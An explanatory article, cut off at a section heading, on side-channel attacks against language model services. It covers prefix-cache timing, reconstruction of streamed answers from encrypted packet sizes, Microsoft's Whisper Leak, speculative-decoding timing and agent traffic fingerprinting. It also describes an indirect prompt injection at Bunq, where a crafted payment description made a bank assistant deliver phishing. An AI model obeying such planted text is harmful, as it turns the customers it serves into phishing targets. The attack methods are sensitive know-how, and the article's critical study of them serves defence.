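# Side-channel attacks on large language model systems and the defences against them

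## What counts as a side-channel attack on a language model system

A side-channel attack learns a secret from the by-products of a computation, such as the time it takes, the power it draws or the size of the messages it produces. The attacker does not need a password or a flaw in the encryption. Such attacks were first known as a threat to cryptographic devices. In recent years researchers have found that they also work against services built on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. People share personal stories and sensitive details with these chatbots when seeking advice. *Beyond Data Privacy* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of privacy risks in language model systems, describes the resulting chat histories as a rich store of private information.

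### Definition

The definition of a side-channel attack has widened, as two glossary entries from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) show. The older entry, *Side-Channel Attack*, limits the attack to leakage from a physical cryptosystem and lists timing, power consumption, electromagnetic radiation and sound as the signals. The newer entry, *side channel*, comes from a 2025 guide to attacks on machine learning and applies to any program. An attacker infers a secret from the program's non-functional characteristics, such as execution time or memory use, or from indirect effects of the hardware.

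In cryptography, for example, a chip might decrypt a message by working through a secret key one bit at a time. It squares a number for every bit, and also does a multiplication when the bit is 1. The multiplication takes extra time and power, so someone who records the chip's power draw sees a longer burst of activity at every 1 and can read the key off the trace. Paul Kocher, Joshua Jaffe and Benjamin Jun introduced this kind of power analysis to the open research community in 1998. An attacker who can measure only time has to work harder. IEEE's *Side-channel Attacks* describes measuring many operations and working out statistically which branch of the code ran each time, and from that the bits of the key.

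A side-channel attack exploits one implementation of a cipher, and another implementation of the same cipher may leak nothing. Breaking the cipher itself means finding a weakness in its mathematics, which puts every device that uses it at risk. An attacker can likewise use a side channel against a chatbot without breaking its encryption, because its connection uses TLS, the standard encryption for web traffic, which hides the words of a conversation but not the size and timing of the packets.

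A side channel also differs from a covert channel, in which the sender cooperates. Butler Lampson coined the term "covert channel" in 1973 for channels not intended for transferring information, such as a program's effect on system load. A program written to smuggle data past an access rule could keep the machine busy to signal a 1 and idle to signal a 0, while an accomplice measured the load. In a side channel, the system leaks information through its normal operation without a deliberate sender, as when a server answers one prompt sooner than another.

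### The path of a request

A bank customer asks the assistant in the bank's app to summarise recent transactions. The app encrypts the question and sends it to a server, but anyone on the route can still see which service the customer contacted, when, and how many bytes went each way.

The server decrypts the question, puts the bank's standing instructions in front of it and splits the whole text into tokens. Tokens are the units the model reads and writes, and each can be a single character, part of a word or a whole word. As the model processes the prompt, it computes intermediate results called keys and values for each token. The server stores these in a KV cache so that the model does not have to recompute them for every new token of the answer. The server cannot return any of the answer until the model has processed the prompt, and engineers call this wait the time to first token.

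Many servers keep the KV cache after an answer ends. When a later request begins with the same text, such as the same standing instructions, the server reuses the stored results and starts answering sooner. This is called prefix caching, and an attacker can use the time to first token to infer what the server has recently processed. *CacheSolidarity* (2026) found that cache hits were noticeably faster than misses only beyond a certain prefix length, and that larger models were more exposed. A server may also leak only when traffic is light, because long queues can delay every request enough to hide the difference.

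After processing the prompt, the model generates its answer one token at a time. Many systems speed this up with speculative decoding, in which a small draft model guesses several tokens ahead and the main model checks the guesses in a single step. More of the guesses are correct when the text is predictable, so predictable text arrives faster. The speed of an answer and the number of tokens produced at each step therefore reveal some information about its content.

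Providers usually run requests from many customers, called tenants, on the same machines, in batches that share a graphics card and its memory. One tenant's work can therefore affect the delays another tenant observes. *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* (2026) reports that the delay between tokens rose as the KV cache filled in tests on two Qwen3 models. An attacker can use this signal to infer how heavily the server is loaded, which helps in slowing it down, but the signal alone does not reveal what anyone wrote.

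In the bank example, the model cannot answer from what it learned in training. It has to call a tool that fetches the customer's transaction records from the bank's own systems. The application then adds the records to the prompt and runs the model again. A language model system that can use tools and take actions over several steps is called an agent. Each tool call can add a pause that an observer may notice, and if the tool belongs to an outside company, that company receives whatever the agent puts into the call. Tool calls can also add text written by other people to the prompt. For example, a transaction record includes a payment description written by whoever sent the payment.

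Finally, the answer travels back to the user. Most chat services stream it, sending each piece as the model generates it, so a packet holds one or a few tokens plus a wrapper of nearly constant size. *So schützen wir unsere KI-Produkte vor auf Token-Länge basierenden Seitenkanalangriffen*, the German version of a post by the web infrastructure company Cloudflare, gives an example. Cloudflare's engineers asked a model about Portugal and recorded the encrypted reply. A packet of length 95 carried the token "Port" and one of length 93 carried "ug". By subtracting the wrapper's length of 91, an observer can tell that the tokens are four and two letters long. Cloudflare has since patched its products.

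### Four attacker positions

What an attacker can do with these signals depends on where the attacker stands.

| Position | What the attacker can see | What the attacker can change |
|---|---|---|
| Someone watching the network | Size, timing and direction of encrypted packets, and the service at the other end | Nothing, if the attacker only listens |
| Another tenant | Timing of the answers to the attacker's own requests | The attacker's own prompts and, through them, what the shared cache holds |
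| A program on the same machine | Traces of activity in the processor, memory or graphics card | The state of that shared hardware |
| The author of outside content | Often nothing of the user's session | Text, images or data that the model will read |

Several kinds of attacker can be in a position to observe a user's network traffic. Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025) presents an attack that infers the topic of a conversation from packet sizes and timings. Its examples of possible attackers are a state agency at the internet provider, someone on the local network and someone on the same Wi-Fi router. An attacker who only listens sends no requests to the service, so there are no suspicious requests for the provider to find in its logs. Much of the published work assumes an attacker in this network position, including most of the experiments in the three papers whose abstracts appear in Schneier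 on Security's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* (February 2026).

Another tenant sees less of the victim's traffic but can test guesses by sending requests. The attacker in *Mirage* (2026) is an ordinary customer of the model's API who cannot read other users' prompts or inspect the cache, but knows a public prompt template and something about the subject. From these, the attacker prepares candidate continuations, perhaps with a model trained for the purpose, then sends them and looks for the one that returns early. Between rounds, the attacker can send dummy requests to push old entries out of the cache. The attack counts as a success if it picks out the true continuation significantly more often than chance.

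In practice, the attack works only if the attacker's requests reach the machine that holds the victim's cache. *Agent-Assisted Side-Channel Attacks on Non-Prefix KV Cache in RAG* (2026) assumes this will eventually happen in a densely shared service. That is plausible for a large public service whose operator spreads tenants' requests across shared machines, but it does not hold for an institution that rents servers for its sole use.

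Even when a model has only one user, another program on the same machine can attack it through the processor cache, a small, fast memory inside the chip that is unrelated to the KV cache. Programs on the same processor share this cache, and IEEE notes that timing attacks on it can cross the boundaries between processes and even between virtual machines in a cloud. *Detokenization Leaks* (2026) uses cache traces to reconstruct the output of models that run locally. An organisation that moves a model onto its own computers to keep conversations off the internet still has to consider what else runs on those computers.

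Another kind of attacker writes outside content, which is anything the model reads that comes from neither the user nor the operator. In a test at Bunq, a digital bank, the attacker only had to send a transfer of €0.02 with a crafted payment description. When the customer later asked the assistant about recent transactions, the assistant read the description along with the other records and delivered a personalised phishing message. *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) reports that the attacker needed no access to the customer's device. Vissers and Van hamme work for Blue41, which sells security for AI agents, so this is a vendor's account of its own test. The test shows that the attack was possible at one bank, but it doesn't measure how often criminals try it.

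### Leaks out and influence in

Strictly defined, a side channel carries information out of a system. The network observer, the neighbouring tenant and the program on the same machine all exploit such channels. The definition excludes the payment description at Bunq, which carried influence into the system.

The term "side channel" is sometimes used more widely, to include what researchers call indirect prompt injection. Hacksplaining's *indirect injection*, a lesson on a training site for software developers, describes the attacker as someone who "finds a side channel to inject their malicious prompt", meaning a way into the model other than the user's own prompt. The definition in *Indirect*, by MITRE, a US non-profit organisation that maintains catalogues of attack techniques, refers instead to a "separate data channel", with text from databases and websites as examples. Du and colleagues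 also distinguish prompt injection from side-channel attacks, and discuss it under information exfiltration, the unauthorised transfer of data out of a system.

Some general definitions of a side-channel attack, like the wider use of the term, include attacks that influence a program, but these attacks work through indirect effects of the system or its hardware. TechTarget's *What is a side-channel attack?* includes both influencing a program and gathering information from it through such effects. MITRE's *Side-Channel Attack*, an entry in a catalogue of threats to spacecraft, covers attackers who steer execution with voltage glitches, laser pulses and targeted radiation, which flip bits or make a processor skip a check. An instruction hidden in an email needs no such effect, because it reaches the model through the ordinary input and the hardware runs as designed.

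*Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (nccdavid, 2024), from the security firm NCC Group, includes a borderline case. It uses "side-channel attacks" for a method of uncovering an image generator's hidden prompt, in which the attacker requests many images and studies what they have in common. Information does leak, as the strict meaning requires, but it leaks through the images the system is meant to deliver. On a narrow reading of the NIST definition, this is an inference from output rather than a side channel.

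The direction in which information flows determines which defence can work. If the bank pads every packet to the same size, the network observer can no longer see the token lengths, but the payment description still reaches the model word for word over the encrypted connection. If the bank instead limits the assistant to records that the customer asking the question may see, a manipulated assistant can do less harm, but the packet sizes do not change. nccdavid recommends limits of this kind, arguing that current models do not separate data from instructions and that the controls must therefore sit around the model. Access control refuses requests that break a rule, but a side-channel leak involves no such request, because the customer was entitled to the answer and the server was entitled to send it.

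Supervisors' questions to banks also mostly concern the actions of AI agents rather than side-channel leaks. Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), which draws on Reuters reporting from unnamed sources, describes US regulators asking what limits banks place on AI agents, how they monitor and approve the agents' actions, and how they can shut the agents down. Effective controls of this kind would reduce the damage from an injected instruction but would not stop an eavesdropper from measuring packets. A risk officer whose supplier claims to have "dealt with side channels" should ask whether the supplier means injected instructions or eavesdropping.

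### A classification from 2025 and its gaps

In their survey, Du and colleagues sort side-channel attacks on chatbots into three types. Inference timing attacks measure how fast the model generates text. Under speculative decoding, this speed depends on how predictable the text is, so an attacker may be able to infer the topic of a conversation. Cache timing attacks exploit the fact that a response starts sooner when the prompt begins with the same text as a cached one. This can expose the beginning of another user's prompt and sometimes, through repeated guessing, all of it. In what Du and colleagues call keylogging attacks, the attacker derives token lengths from the size and timing of packets, then uses regular patterns in language to reconstruct the text.

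The scheme is a convenient way to organise the literature up to 2025, but it does not sort attacks by a single criterion. Two of its types are named for the source of a delay, while keylogging is named for what the attacker is after. Some attacks fit two types. *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, one of the papers featured by Schneier on Security, describes an attack that recovers the pattern of right and wrong guesses in speculative decoding from packet sizes or from the number of tokens in each step. Its mechanism belongs with inference timing, but its signal belongs with keylogging. The types also don't specify where the attacker has to be, which is usually the first thing a defending institution needs to know.

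The survey's account of caching is also too narrow for newer systems, because it covers only servers that reuse stored results when two prompts begin alike. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where the system looks up documents and inserts them into the prompt, some servers also reuse the results for a document that appears in the middle. *Agent-Assisted Side-Channel Attacks on Non-Prefix KV Cache in RAG* describes a two-phase attack on this reuse. The attacker first uses timing to work out how many tokens the victim's hidden context contains, then tries to recover the content with the help of an auxiliary language model. The attack requires attacker and victim to draw on a shared body of documents. With prompts of about 16,000 tokens and a sample of 30, cache hits still produced a distinct shift in the time to first token.

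Hardware is the largest omission. None of the three types covers an attack from a program on the same machine, so *Detokenization Leaks* does not fit the scheme. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) cites other work that the scheme leaves out, including an attack on mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their specialised parts, another on the partitioned cache of Nvidia graphics cards, and older work on power measurements that software can take without a probe. Some of this work appeared too late for a survey from 2025, but the work on processor caches and power was published early enough to include.

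Du and colleagues discuss countermeasures to exfiltration but offer none for their side-channel types. Later proposals tend to address one channel each. *Mirage* defends against timing leaks from prefix caching and expressly excludes leaks through token counts and hardware. An operator who adopts its defence still needs another one against an observer on the network.

The survey is also wrong to say that the "keylogging" attack captures what users type. The attack reconstructs the assistant's side of the conversation. The Ben-Gurion University paper with "Remote Keylogging Attack" in its title describes a side channel for reading "encrypted responses from AI Assistants", as quoted in Cloudflare's *Mitigating a token-length side-channel attack in our AI products*. A chat app normally sends the user's question in one piece, so the packets do not reveal its individual tokens, while the answer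 streams back a little at a time. Reading the answer still exposes the user, because an answer about a medical condition or a debt generally makes the question clear.

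## Inferring conversations from the sizes of encrypted packets

### Why encryption leaves length visible

The encryption that protects most web traffic does not hide the length of a message. The ciphers generate a stream of random-looking bytes from a secret key and combine it with the message one byte at a time, so each byte of text becomes one byte of ciphertext. Microsoft explains that, leaving compression aside, the encrypted message is as long as the original plus a constant, which covers extras such as the code used to detect tampering. A block cipher used on its own pads each message to a multiple of, for example, 16 bytes, which obscures small differences in length. Common TLS settings turn the block cipher into a stream cipher, which removes the need for this padding.

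When a service streams an answer one token at a time, an observer learns the length of each token, in order. A 200-token answer produces a sequence of 200 lengths, which very few other answers would match. If the service sent the whole answer in one piece, the observer would learn only its total length, which many other answers share.

In Cloudflare's Portugal example, an observer who didn't know the size of the wrapper could still tell that "Port" was two letters longer than "ug", because subtracting one packet size (93) from the other (95) cancels out the wrapper's constant size. The observer can also easily find that size by opening an account and inspecting their own traffic, or by looking for the smallest packet in the stream, which probably carries a single character.

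Some services used to resend the whole answer so far with each new token. Each packet was therefore larger than the last, and the difference gave the length of the newest token. Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024) found this pattern in ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot in *What Was Your Prompt?*. Most of the assistants they examined leaked token lengths, though not all in this way.

### From token lengths back to text

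Many sentences can still share the same sequence of token lengths. "I need more details about your rash." gives the lengths 1, 5, 5, 8, 6, 5, 5 and 1, since most tokens include the space before the word. Replacing "more" with "some" gives the same sequence. Weiss and colleagues also consider a sentence with gaps for a four-letter noun and a five-letter noun. English has at least 880 of the first and 905 of the second, so there are almost 800,000 ways to fill the gaps.

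The researchers used a language model to choose among the candidates. They first cut the sequence into rough sentences, because a token of length 1 is almost always a punctuation mark (even the word "a" normally brings a space with it). They then trained two copies of T5, a freely available model built for tasks such as translation, to turn lengths into words. One copy handled the opening of an answer. The other handled each later sentence and also received the text already guessed for the sentence before it, because a sentence about itch cream makes another one about itch cream likely. The attack ran each model several times and kept the guess with the highest confidence.

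The training data came from a public collection of about 570,000 dialogues with GPT-4. Chatbots open their answers with stock phrases and repeat familiar structures, so a model trained on enough of these answers can often complete the pattern. When Weiss and colleagues trained the same attack on ordinary web text instead, its success rate fell from over half to 5%.

Weiss and colleagues reported that the attack accurately reconstructed 29% of responses' first segments, which are roughly their first sentences, and inferred the topic of 55%. Over whole responses, it inferred the topic of 38%. For the peer-reviewed version, they removed test prompts that closely resembled training prompts. In that version, the attack accurately reconstructed 27% of first segments and inferred the topic of 53%. Over whole responses, it accurately reconstructed about 9% and inferred the topic of 38%.

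Weiss and colleagues also defined "inferring the topic" generously. They used software to score how similar the inferred sentence was in meaning to the original, with 1 as a perfect match, and counted any score above 0.5 as a success. The threshold had support from a survey in which 100 people recruited online judged 50 pairs of sentences, and most thought that pairs scoring above about 0.5 gave away the content or topic. But in one success, the original sentence was about alcohol and liver function, while the inferred one was about alcohol and sleep patterns. In another, the original was about foods that help mental focus, and the inferred sentence was about foods that help with weight loss. In both cases, an eavesdropper would have learned the general subject but been wrong about the user's concern.

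The attack was also less successful on prompts about subjects absent from its training data, where Weiss and colleagues saw the success rate drop from 53% to 28%. In traffic captured from live services, the success rate was 38% for ChatGPT in a browser and 41% for Copilot, although the attack's models were trained only on GPT-4's answers. The rate was 18% for OpenAI's API, which sent tokens in pairs.

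Cloudflare tried the attack with a notebook that the researchers supplied. Its engineers reproduced the notebook's examples but found that accuracy "varied immensely" with other responses and language models. They also pointed out that the attacker cannot check a guess against the original, and so cannot tell whether a fluent reconstruction is nearly perfect or matches only in its conjunctions.

### Whisper Leak

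Microsoft's Whisper Leak attack, published in November 2025, is designed to find people discussing a particular subject without recovering any text. Microsoft also tested it on services that send several tokens at a time.

The researchers chose the legality of money laundering as their target topic. They had a language model write 100 versions of a question about it, such as "Is it illegal to clean dirty money?", and sent each version 100 times to every service they tested. For the background, they sent 11,716 unrelated questions from the question-and-answer site Quora, once each. They inserted extra spaces at random to make every request different, so that cached answers would not distort the timing. They recorded the replies on cloud machines running tcpdump, a tool for capturing network traffic. From each reply they kept two sequences, the sizes of the encrypted records and the gaps between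 their arrivals.

They trained three kinds of classifier to separate target conversations from background ones:

- LightGBM builds a long series of small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones.
- A bidirectional LSTM is a neural network that reads a sequence in both directions.
- DistilBERT is a small pre-trained language model. The researchers sorted sizes and gaps into 50 levels each and gave the model a new "word" for every level.

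The researchers ran each classifier on packet sizes alone, timing alone and both together. They kept 20 of the 100 versions of the question out of training to test whether a classifier could recognise new wordings. They repeated this with five random splits and reported the median.

Precision is the share of such a classifier's alarms that are right, and recall is the share of target conversations it catches. If 20 conversations are about money laundering and the classifier flags ten, eight of them correctly, its precision is 80% and its recall is 40%. The classifier gives every conversation a probability, and the observer chooses the threshold for raising an alarm. Lowering the threshold catches more targets but usually raises more false alarms. Plotting precision against recall for every possible threshold gives a curve, and the area under this precision-recall curve (AUPRC) sums up performance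 in one figure. A perfect classifier scores 100%, and random guessing scores the share of targets in the data, which was a little under half here.

Microsoft tested 28 models as various providers hosted them. The selection below shows the best median score that any of the three classifiers achieved.

| Model and host | Sizes and timing, or the better of the two | Sizes only | Timing only | Estimated tokens per message |
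|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large (Mistral) | 100.0% | 100.0% | 64.3% | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek) | 99.4% | 99.4% | 65.4% | 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5 Plus (Alibaba) | 99.1% | 99.0% | 67.4% | 4.4 |
| GPT-4o mini (OpenAI) | 98.6% | 98.6% | 76.7% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o mini (Microsoft) | 93.4% | 93.2% | 81.8% | 1.0 |
| Claude 3 Haiku (Anthropic) | 91.2% | 80.1% | 80.0% | 6.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 84.0% | 78.5% | 83.4% | 17.7 |
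| Nova Lite (Amazon) | 71.2% | 70.5% | 67.7% | 2.2 |

Microsoft reports that 17 models scored above 98%, but its detailed results show only 12 above that mark, a 13th at exactly 98.0%, and 17 above 97%. Those 17 include the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1-mini, so being trained to work through a problem before answering gave no protection in this test.

For most of the models on which the attack scored highest, packet sizes alone gave nearly the same score as sizes and timing together. Timing mattered more for Claude 3 Haiku, where the attack scored about 80% with either signal alone and 91% with both. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, which sent almost 18 tokens per message, timing was the better signal. Grouping tokens obscures their individual lengths but still leaves a pattern in the timing of messages. Grouping did not reliably protect a service, since the attack still scored 99% on Qwen2.5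 Plus, which grouped more than four tokens. Scores for GPT-4o mini also differed between OpenAI and Microsoft, so a bank cannot judge its exposure from the model's name alone.

### The base-rate problem

The scores come from data in which nearly half the conversations were about money laundering. The topic would be rare on a real network, so a larger share of the alarms would be false.

Suppose an observer records 10,001 conversations, of which one is about money laundering. A classifier that wrongly flags only 1% of the others raises 100 false alarms. It can raise at most one true alarm, so an investigator who followed up all 101 would be right once. In general, with N background conversations for each target, a recall of r and a false-positive rate of f:

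precision = r / (r + N × f)

If there is one target for every 10,000 background conversations, the classifier, at a recall of 20%, catches on average one target for every 50,000 background conversations. For at least half of its alarms to be correct, it can raise no more than one false alarm over the same 50,000.

Microsoft therefore projected its results to a ratio of 10,000 background conversations for each target. For 17 of the 28 models, the projected precision was 100% at 5%, 10% and 20% recall. At these recall levels, an observer would miss at least 80% of the target conversations, but every conversation flagged would be a target. Eight of the models still had 100% precision at 50% recall. At the low end, Nova Lite's precision was at most 0.1%. At 20% recall, precision was 100% for one version of GPT-4o mini and 1.5% for the other, although their AUPRC scores differed by only five points.

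The 100% precision figure rests on less evidence than it seems to. For o1-mini, precision fell from 100% at 20% recall to 10.5% at 50% recall. By the precision formula, 10.5% corresponds to one false alarm in about 2,350 background conversations. A fifth of the 11,716 Quora questions is 2,343, so a single false alarm in a test set of that size would produce the drop. If that is what happened, "100% precision" means that the classifier raised no false alarms in roughly 2,340 background conversations. By the usual statistical rule for zero events, that result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about one in 780. With 10,000 background conversations for each target conversation, that rate would produce about 13 false alarms per target conversation and a precision of about 1.5% at 20% recall. The true precision could lie anywhere between 1.5% and 100%, and determining it would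 take a test with far more background traffic. Microsoft acknowledges that the figures are projections, limited by the volume and variety of its data.

The ratio also depends on whom the observer is watching. At an internet provider with millions of customers, it may be higher than 10,000 to 1. In a bank's compliance department, perhaps one conversation in 50 concerns money laundering. A classifier with a 1% false-positive rate and 50% recall would then be right about half the time it raised an alarm, which is useful to someone trying to learn when an investigation has begun. Several alarms about the same person would be stronger evidence than one, but not as strong as if the alarms were independent, because someone who asks one harmless question that resembles the target topic is likely to ask more.

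Other features of the experiment limit how far its results apply to real surveillance. The classifier recognises one topic and recovers no text, and an observer has to collect new data and train again for each additional topic or service. All 100 target questions were versions of one question, and many invite much the same answer, while the background questions ranged from rainbows to coding bootcamps. The test therefore gives little indication of whether the classifier could tell money laundering from a similar topic such as tax evasion. The traffic came from single questions sent through APIs by machines in a data centre, without the interruptions in connection that a phone on a train would have. Microsoft collected all of it before OpenAI, Mistral, xAI and Microsoft itself deployed fixes.

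Some of these limits could also mean that the results understate the risk to users. In Microsoft's larger set of 121,111 conversations with GPT-4o, every classifier improved with more training data, and the one based on DistilBERT improved most. The researchers expect longer conversations to leak more than single questions, but did not test this. Making the model's answers more random had no statistically significant effect.

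### Recovering whole conversations

*NetEcho* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which appeared a month before Whisper Leak, describes a more ambitious attack that aims to recover both the answer and the user's question. The stream of packet sizes doesn't contain the question's wording, so the attack has to infer it from the answer.

As an ordinary user, the attacker first sends thousands of questions to the application the victim uses and stores each conversation with the traffic it produced. After capturing a victim's traffic, the attacker retrieves the stored conversations with the most similar traffic. A language model on the attacker's computer then writes an answer in the style of these examples, and the attack blocks any token whose length does not fit the captured packets. A second model rewrites the retrieved questions until they suit the recovered answer. Finally, the attacker sends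 the guessed questions to the application, compares the new traffic with the victim's and repeats the process up to three times.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on medical and legal questions and reported an average success rate of 95%. They counted an attempt as successful if the recovered question and answer were on average at least 50% similar to the originals. This threshold was too low to show much in the medical test. The questions followed a template, so those retrieved from the attacker's own collection already had a similarity in meaning of 0.94 to the victim's before reconstruction began. After three rounds, the similarity was between 0.94 and 0.96.

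The legal test gives better evidence. For DeepSeek's chatbot, the character-by-character match with the true answer was 0.42 for the retrieved examples and 0.90 for the recovered answer. With GPT-4o's API, which sends about two tokens per packet, the recovered answer reached only 0.49. Token lengths can therefore add a lot to what an attacker already knows about an application's users, but how much they add depends on how many tokens the service sends in each packet.

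NetEcho also includes a simpler test of topics. A classifier using the DeepSeek chatbot's traffic picked the right disease out of ten 98% of the time and the right type of legal clause out of ten 93% of the time. With traffic from GPT-4o's API, the figures were 73% and 81%. They rose to 92% and 89% when Zhang and colleagues built their own chatbot on a GPT model, because the chatbot passed the answer on to the user one token at a time. A bank that builds an assistant on another company's model can therefore leak information between its own server and the customer, even if the model's supplier groups tokens.

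### Broader tests and agents

Studies so far have used different models, questions and methods, so their scores are hard to compare. To make results easier to compare, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) built a common test set in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*. They collected 60,000 exchanges by sending 60 prompts 100 times to each of ten open models. The prompts fall into six categories, including summarisation, code generation and mathematical reasoning.

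A classifier using only the traffic from the model to the user assigned prompts it had never seen to the right category 67% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. It most often confused code with mathematics, since both lead to long answers in several steps. Request size alone gave 52% accuracy. The total size distinguishes a pasted document from a one-line query, even without the lengths of individual tokens.

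Timing was a stronger signal here than in Whisper Leak. Timing alone gave 55% accuracy, compared with 49% for packet sizes. One likely reason is that Pouryousef and colleagues ran the models themselves and recorded packets as they left the server, before internet delays could change the gaps between them. An eavesdropper near the user would get noisier timing measurements.

An attacker needs a topic classifier trained for the right service, and could choose one by first identifying the model. In the same benchmark, Pouryousef and colleagues used encrypted traffic alone and were about 96% accurate at identifying which of the ten models had produced an answer, and 92% accurate with 20 candidate models. In all these tests, the correct answer was always among the classifier's options, whereas an observer of a real network will also encounter models and subjects that were not in the training data.

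An agent's traffic gives an eavesdropper more information than a chatbot's because the agent plans, calls tools and returns to the model repeatedly. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (October 2025) presents AgentPrint, an attack that uses the encrypted traffic between a user and an agent to infer which agent it is and what it is doing. The paper also reports that a record of the agents a person uses can point to their occupation. AgentPrint identified agents with an F1 score, a combined measure of precision and recall, of 0.866.

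Companies could in principle use the same method to find agents that staff have installed without permission. According to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), they would need a place on the network to capture traffic and a trained model for each agent and provider. The result would be a probability that doesn't identify the program or the person responsible. An outside attacker needs the same two things, although one who controls a Wi-Fi router can already capture traffic.

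Pouryousef and colleagues extended the analysis to teams of agents working together. The observer saw the encrypted traffic between the agents and their models but not the messages among the agents. A classifier correctly identified the kind of task about 85% of the time, choosing from ten kinds that included contract analysis and clinical reasoning. Without any features based on size, the pattern of calls and pauses still allowed an accuracy of 54% to 59%, compared with 10% for guessing. With traffic from only one agent, accuracy was 67% or 78%, depending on how the team was organised.

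All the agents in this experiment used the same small model on the researchers' own server, so the results do not show how well the attack would work on a commercial service. The attack also depended on knowing how the team was organised. A classifier trained on teams with a central planner and tested on teams whose members communicate directly, or the other way round, was right only 52% of the time, compared with 83% when the training and test teams were organised the same way.

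## Inferring content from the timing of text generation

Speculative decoding speeds up the generation of predictable text, so the speed at which a server generates an answer can depend on the answer's content. An eavesdropper can measure these changes in speed even though the traffic is encrypted. Even at a steady speed, a longer answer takes more time, and in some applications the length of the answer reveals secret information.

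### How speculative decoding works

A language model has to finish one token before it starts the next, because each token depends on all the earlier ones. Checking text is quicker than writing it. Given a run of proposed tokens, the model can work out in a single pass how likely it would have been to write each of them, and that pass takes little longer than producing one token. Speculative decoding uses this difference in a repeating cycle:

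1. A small, fast draft model guesses the next few tokens.
2. The main model scores all the guesses in one pass.
3. The server accepts the guesses in order until the main model rejects one, then discards that guess and everything after it.
4. The main model adds one token of its own, either to replace the rejected guess or, if it rejected none, to continue the text.

Suppose the draft model guesses four tokens. If the main model accepts all four, it adds a fifth, and five tokens arrive together. If it rejects the first, the server discards all four guesses and sends only the main model's replacement token. If it rejects the third, the server sends the two accepted guesses and a replacement, so three tokens arrive together.

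When the main model always picks its most likely token, the server accepts a guess only if it matches that token. Chatbots often choose tokens partly at random, and the server then accepts a guess with probability min(1, p/q), where p and q are the probabilities that the main model and the draft model gave the guessed token. For example, if the draft model gave a token a probability of 0.8 and the main model gave it 0.6, the server has a 75% chance of accepting it. After a rejection, the server draws the replacement from an adjusted distribution, so the finished text follows the same probabilities as if the main model had written it alone, and the extra speed doesn't reduce quality.

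Jones, Yuan and Maffeis (2026), in *Speedbumps*, derive the expected number of accepted guesses in a cycle. If every guess has the same chance r of acceptance once the earlier ones have passed, a cycle with four guesses yields on average

1 + r + r² + r³ + r⁴ tokens.

At r = 0.9, each cycle produces about 4.1 tokens, and at r = 0.5 about 1.9. Since each cycle takes roughly the same time, the more predictable text appears about twice as fast. Jones and colleagues use their analysis to write text that causes rejections and slows a service down, which is an attack on availability rather than secrecy.

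An eavesdropper can count the tokens in a cycle from the number of packets in a burst or the size of a single packet. In the NetEcho study, Zhang and colleagues saw both at DeepSeek, whose servers use a related technique called multi-token prediction. The website sent one token per packet, in bursts of one, three, two and one. The API put each group into a single packet. A one-token packet was about 266 bytes, so an 804-byte packet had to contain three tokens. From these counts, an eavesdropper can tell where the quick guesses were right, and so which parts of the answer were predictable, but not what the words were.

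### A game for measuring the leak

Cryptographers often define secrecy through an indistinguishability game, in which an observer tries to tell two cases apart. Carlini and Nasr (2024), in *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, apply the idea to chatbots:

1. Choose a yes-or-no question about a conversation, such as "Is this a request for medical advice?"
2. The user flips a fair coin and sends a message for which the answer is yes or one for which it is no.
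3. The model streams its reply under perfect encryption, so the observer sees only the times t₁, t₂, …, tₙ at which the tokens arrive.
4. The observer guesses which kind of message the user sent.

An observer who learns nothing from the timing is right half the time, and anyone who reliably does better has found a leak. *Isonomy*, a 2026 paper on timing leaks from shared caches, expresses the best possible result as

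probability of a correct guess = (1 + ε)/2,

where ε is the observer's advantage. An advantage of 0 means the observer might as well flip another coin, and an advantage of 1 means the observer is always right. An accuracy of 60% corresponds to an advantage of 0.2.

A provider that claims to leak nothing has to keep the attacker's advantage in the game near zero for every question, from the message's broad topic to whether it contains a particular number. But winning the game is much easier than picking out one conversation on a busy network, because the coin makes half of the messages targets, so the base-rate problem does not arise.

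### The attacks of 2024

Carlini and Nasr ran open models on their own server and recorded the arrival times of encrypted packets. They tested five published techniques that generate predictable text faster, including speculative decoding. Their simplest test compared a request for the first 50 numbers in order with a request for 50 random numbers. They limited each answer to 150 tokens so that its length would not reveal the request, and the attack still distinguished the two almost every time.

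In a more realistic test, simulated users asked for either medical advice or programming help, and ChatGPT wrote their follow-up messages. After eight follow-ups, the attack identified the topic in 89.5% to 99.8% of conversations, depending on the technique. Longer conversations gave it more timings to analyse. However, the observer knew that every conversation was about one of two very different subjects, whereas in Microsoft's Whisper Leak test the observer looked for one subject among many.

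Carlini and Nasr tested whether commercial services used similar techniques by timing the first 100 tokens of easy answers, such as counting to 100, and of hard ones, such as writing a program to test for prime numbers. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 was equally fast on both. A preview of its successor was 10% faster on the easy answers, and the version released in April 2024 was twice as fast on them. The attack became more successful with each release.

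On GPT-3.5, the least exposed of the OpenAI models tested, the attack distinguished the two number requests with 94.7% accuracy, an advantage of 0.89. On Claude 3 Opus, accuracy was at first only 60%, because Anthropic's server sometimes put several tokens into one packet, which disturbed the timing pattern. But each token came in its own wrapper of about 150 bytes, so the packet's size revealed how many tokens it held. After the researchers corrected for the grouping, accuracy rose to 100%.

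The ChatGPT website was harder to attack. Carlini and Nasr's original classifier was less than 30% accurate there, so they trained a neural network on both packet timing and packet sizes. It distinguished medical questions from programming questions with 79% accuracy for GPT-4 and 82% for GPT-4o, and identified the language of a story from ten options almost half the time. Because the network also used packet sizes, these figures overstate what timing alone would reveal.

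An attacker also has to keep the classifier up to date. Over a month of testing, a classifier trained on the first day kept working on two Claude models, gradually lost accuracy on GPT-4, and suddenly dropped to chance on GPT-3.5, probably because OpenAI had changed how it served the model.

### Recovering a secret number

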